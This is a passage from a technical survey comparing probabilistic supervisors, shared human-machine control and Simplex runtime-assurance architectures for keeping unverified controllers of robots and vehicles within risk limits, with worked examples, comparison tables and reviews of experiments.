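The supervisor forbids a and c, which lowers the risk to 0.16 whatever the operator wants. But the operator has no choices left, and the system overrules half of the commands. The risk is also lower than required, because the next most permissive supervisors have a worst-case risk of 0.24.

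Shared control can meet the limit exactly. The compliant policy closest to the operator's picks a and c with probability x each, where

`(0.4 + 0.2x)² = 0.21`

This gives x ≈ 0.291, about 0.209 below the operator's 0.5. If the operator and the machine have equal weights, the machine must pick a and c with probability 0.083, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.083 ≈ 0.291. A quarter of the time, the robot then does something other than what the operator commanded.

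This guarantee depends on the operator's habits. If the operator starts choosing a and c every time, the blended policy picks each of them with probability 0.541, and the risk rises to 0.258. That is above the limit and slightly above the original 0.25.

The engineer could design the blend for the worst operator instead. If the machine always chooses b and d and the operator's weight is 0.291, the risk can't exceed 0.21, whoever the operator is. This blend is equivalent to a randomised supervisor that allows a and c in 29% of runs each. It overrules the original operator less often than the ordinary supervisor does, but the operator can't predict which commands the robot will obey.

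The classical Simplex architecture gives no guarantee for this task. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it, the backup must keep every future state recoverable. From s0 even the safest policy reaches s2 with probability 0.16, so s0 is not in any recoverable region.

A probabilistic version could allow the operator's command whenever switching to the safest policy afterwards would keep the risk within the limit. Action a followed by d has a risk of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is too high. The backup must therefore choose b at the start, and d if the run reaches s1, which gives the same result as the supervisor.

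| Arrangement | Risk, original operator | Risk, operator always picks a and c | Original operator's commands overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0% |
| Supervisor | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Shared control, equal weights | 0.21 | 0.258 | 25% |
| Shared control, designed for the worst operator | 0.184 | 0.21 | 35% |
| Classical Simplex | no guarantee possible | no guarantee possible | – |
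| Probabilistic Simplex | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% |

### A Simplex with a risk limit

Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a probabilistic relative of Simplex called Safe-visor. Its fallback is the policy with the lowest risk over a fixed horizon. At each step, it accepts the unverified controller's command only if

`(chance of surviving the steps so far) · (1 − lowest risk after the command) ≥ 1 − limit`

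The first factor is the product of the survival probabilities of the steps along the observed run. In the two-choice example, this check rejects a at a limit of 0.21 and accepts it at 0.24. At s1 it rejects c at both limits, even after b, because it compares the limit with the full 0.6 risk of c and does not account for only 40% of runs reaching s1. A supervisor that stores the first action could allow c after b at a limit of 0.24.

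The check is strict in this example, but it can be too lenient in others. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and a command has these outcomes:

- With probability 0.1, the system fails at once.
- With probability 0.4, it reaches a risky state where even the safest policy fails with probability 0.2.
- With probability 0.5, it reaches a good state where the safest policy never fails.

The lowest risk after this command is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18, so Safe-visor accepts it. In the good state, it also accepts a second command that fails with probability 0.1, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.23. The published proof assumes that the inequality holds on every run, but it can't hold in the risky state, where the fallback already achieves the lowest possible risk. The theorem seems to need an extra condition. Dividing the allowed risk among the possible next states in advance,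 as the shields with declared budgets do, would avoid the problem.

In simulation, Safe-visor's check kept risk within the set limits. One test required a room to stay between 19 and 21 °C for six hours with a probability of at least 99%. The unverified controller always left the heater off, so without protection the room became too cold in every run. With Safe-visor, 99.02% of a million runs stayed in range, compared with 99.18% under the fallback alone, and Safe-visor accepted 19% of the unverified commands. In a traffic-light test with a risk limit of 0.05%, it accepted 8.5% of commands and 99.958% of runs stayed safe. Each check took about 33 microseconds.

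These guarantees apply to a version of the system divided into cells. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) includes the error from that division in the bound. It also extends the method from keeping the system in a safe region to enforcing requirements about the order of events.

### Assumptions, costs and failures

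The differences in the example come mostly from what each method assumes about the operator and about unavoidable risk. The next table compares the methods more generally, each in its usual form.

| | PCTL supervisor | Shared control with a repaired policy | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | the model's probabilities, or intervals that contain them | the same, and a learned policy for the person | limits on the dynamics and disturbances, and a start inside the recoverable region |
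| What must be trusted | the model, the synthesis tool and the code that blocks actions | the model, the solver, the blending code and the person's consistency | the monitor, the backup, their isolation from other software and the measured state |
| What is guaranteed | a limit on the risk for every allowed policy | a limit on the risk if the person behaves as modelled | no failure while the assumptions hold |
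| Freedom left | any choice among the allowed actions | some influence over each step, depending on the weights | full control until the monitor intervenes |
| Cost at design time | often NP-hard, and exponential in the horizon with hidden states | polynomial in the size of the model, plus demonstrations from each person | proving the backup and finding its region |
| Cost at runtime | usually a table lookup | a weighted average | a prediction and a check in every control period |
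| Typical failure | a wrong probability, an unlabelled hazard or too many forbidden actions | the person changes behaviour | the real dynamics differ from the model, or the monitor switches too late |

A PCTL supervisor is best suited to tasks with a manageable number of states and known probabilities. The welding cell nearly fits this description, since its controller chooses among a few modes and no controller can remove the risk of a missed detection. A supervisor is a poor choice for balancing a pendulum, because a fine grid over angles and speeds would produce a very large model.

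Shared control makes most sense when a person must stay in charge for reasons other than safety, as in a wheelchair. The person's influence is then part of the system's purpose, and a supervisor that allowed only one action per state would defeat that purpose. But if a careless or hostile operator could cause serious harm, the engineer should compute the worst case over all operators or add a filter that checks the final command.

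Simplex fits fast machines with continuous motion that can always reach a safe state, such as a car that can stop. Because the monitor checks only whether the backup could recover, engineers can install a new neural network every week without repeating the proof, as long as the network stays isolated and the machine's dynamics don't change. But the design work does not carry over easily to other machines, because, as Nesti and colleagues point out, the switching rule has to be designed for each use case.

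In their paper on building recoverable regions at run time, Jäger and colleagues also compare ways of protecting a system from an unverified controller. They judge each by the strength of its guarantee, how much it reduces performance, how much computation it needs and how hard it is to certify. They argue that blending is hard to certify even when both controllers are machines, because two opposing commands can cancel out or make the system settle in a state that neither controller was steering towards. Safety filters must solve an optimisation problem before every deadline, and can switch a correction on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region. Jäger and colleagues conclude that Simplex suits systems with little computing power. Their argument from the literature is reasonable, but they did not test the alternatives, and their comparison includes neither PCTL supervisors nor human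 operators.

### Combining the approaches

The monitor in a Simplex architecture can be treated as a policy to synthesise. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a decision problem with two actions, using the safe controller and using the untrusted one. The aim is to use the untrusted controller as much as possible while keeping the system safe. If the outcomes have known probabilities, this problem is an MDP, and supervisor synthesis methods apply to it.

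*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilistic model checking to choose the rule for switching controllers. In its example, a neural network drives a car but occasionally sends commands late because a sensor is slow or a processor is overloaded. The designer has to decide how long to wait before a simpler controller takes over, and which controller to use.

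They first describe the switch as a *timed automaton*, a state machine with clocks:

1. The switch selects a waiting time t and a backup.
2. If new sensor data arrive before t, the neural network issues the next command.
3. Otherwise, the backup takes over, and keeps control until a condition such as the state of the road allows it to return control.
4. The clock goes back to zero and the cycle starts again.

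The method then converts the automaton into an MDP in which the designer's options are actions. A model checker looks for a policy that meets the hard requirements, such as safety, and best balances softer ones, such as comfort and efficiency. The policy may change during the drive or choose waiting times at random. Suppose a short wait has a risk of 0.5% and a comfort score of 70, while a long wait has a risk of 1.5% and a score of 90. If the risk limit is 1%, the switch could choose between them with equal probability once per trip, which would meet the limit on average and give an average score of 80. A fixed choice within the limit could score only 70. Su and colleagues' software uses a graphics processor, and in their tests it handled larger models and more objectives than PRISM and Storm. The safety result still depends on how well the model represents rare delays.

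Another option is to stack a supervisor for the task above a Simplex layer for the motion. The supervisor would decide where a robot may go next, and the Simplex layer would carry out each move without collisions. To combine the two guarantees, if the Simplex layer's assumptions fail with probability at most 0.02% per move, each move in the MDP gets a 0.02% chance of a collision. Over 25 moves this adds up to at most 0.5%, so an overall limit of 2% leaves 1.5% for risks in the task itself. As before, the 0.02% bound must hold whatever the unverified controller does.

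Researchers have published several parts of such a design:

- *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) applies Simplex switching to mission planning. A rover with a low battery changes its destination to the last power station it saw. Assume-guarantee reasoning connects this rule to the controllers below it.
- *SOTER* (2018) builds a robot's software from several Simplex modules. Each keeps its own safety condition, and together these support a requirement for the whole system. No two modules may control the same output.
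- *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) gives one advanced controller two backups, each with its own guarantee. Each backup starts slightly before the conditions it needs would stop holding, so that its guarantee still applies.
- *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) adds an automaton that tracks progress through a temporal-logic requirement. The backup's region then consists of pairs of a system state and an automaton state, so that the same position can be recoverable at one stage of a task and not at another.

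None of these uses a PCTL supervisor as the top layer. Zheng and colleagues come closest to the full stack. In their proposal, verification tools produce monitors and safety constraints, and a Simplex layer enforces them with a verified controller and either shielding or switching. The proposal is a research agenda, so there is no system to evaluate yet.

Simplex can also be combined with blending. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the abrupt handover with a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands, and uses reinforcement learning to find the weights. A gradual handover matters for devices such as pacemakers, which are sensitive to small changes in control. But the usual Simplex proof covers only the backup's commands, and a mixed command may be unsafe. The monitor would have to check the mixed command and be ready to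 switch entirely to the backup.

### Has anyone compared them in an experiment?

No published experiment appears to run a PCTL supervisor, a repaired shared-control policy and a Simplex architecture on the same task. Existing studies compare parts of them.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest comparison, testing three ways of keeping a learning agent safe. *Masking* offers the agent only safe actions, as a supervisor does. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, which resembles Simplex. *Projection* picks the safe action closest to the agent's choice, like a safety filter. All three were safe on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Penalising the agent whenever the safety check intervened improved the results further.

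All three approaches used the same kind of precomputed safe region and aimed for no failures. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent learns under each form of intervention, but it can't be used to compare a probability limit with an absolute guarantee.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) also supports switching for training. Its agents learned to dock a simulated spacecraft while protected by either Simplex switching or a filter that made the smallest possible correction. The researchers then tested them without protection. Simplex with a region defined in advance was the most effective at producing agents that performed consistently well and did not rely on the protection. Agents seem to learn less from small corrections about where the danger lies, though human drivers may find such corrections pleasant.

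With human operators, the evidence on switching and blending is mixed. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) reviews earlier work and warns that frequent transfers of control can reduce both satisfaction and performance. But switching did well in *SAPS* (2026), where participants worked with a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements.

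| Method, simulated tasks | Success | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 100% |
| Blending with equal weights | 44.0% | 46.5% |
| Person takes over when needed | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| "Cosine" method | 75.0% | 42.9% |

Equal blending was no more successful than the person alone, probably because one task required a long movement opposite to the robot's, so the two commands worked against each other. The "cosine" method, which presumably adjusts control according to how closely the two directions agree, did best. On a real robot, 6 of 13 participants preferred taking over, 4 preferred blending, 3 preferred the cosine method, and none preferred working without the robot's help. These methods had no formal guarantee, so the study can inform the choice between switching and blending but not between kinds of proof.
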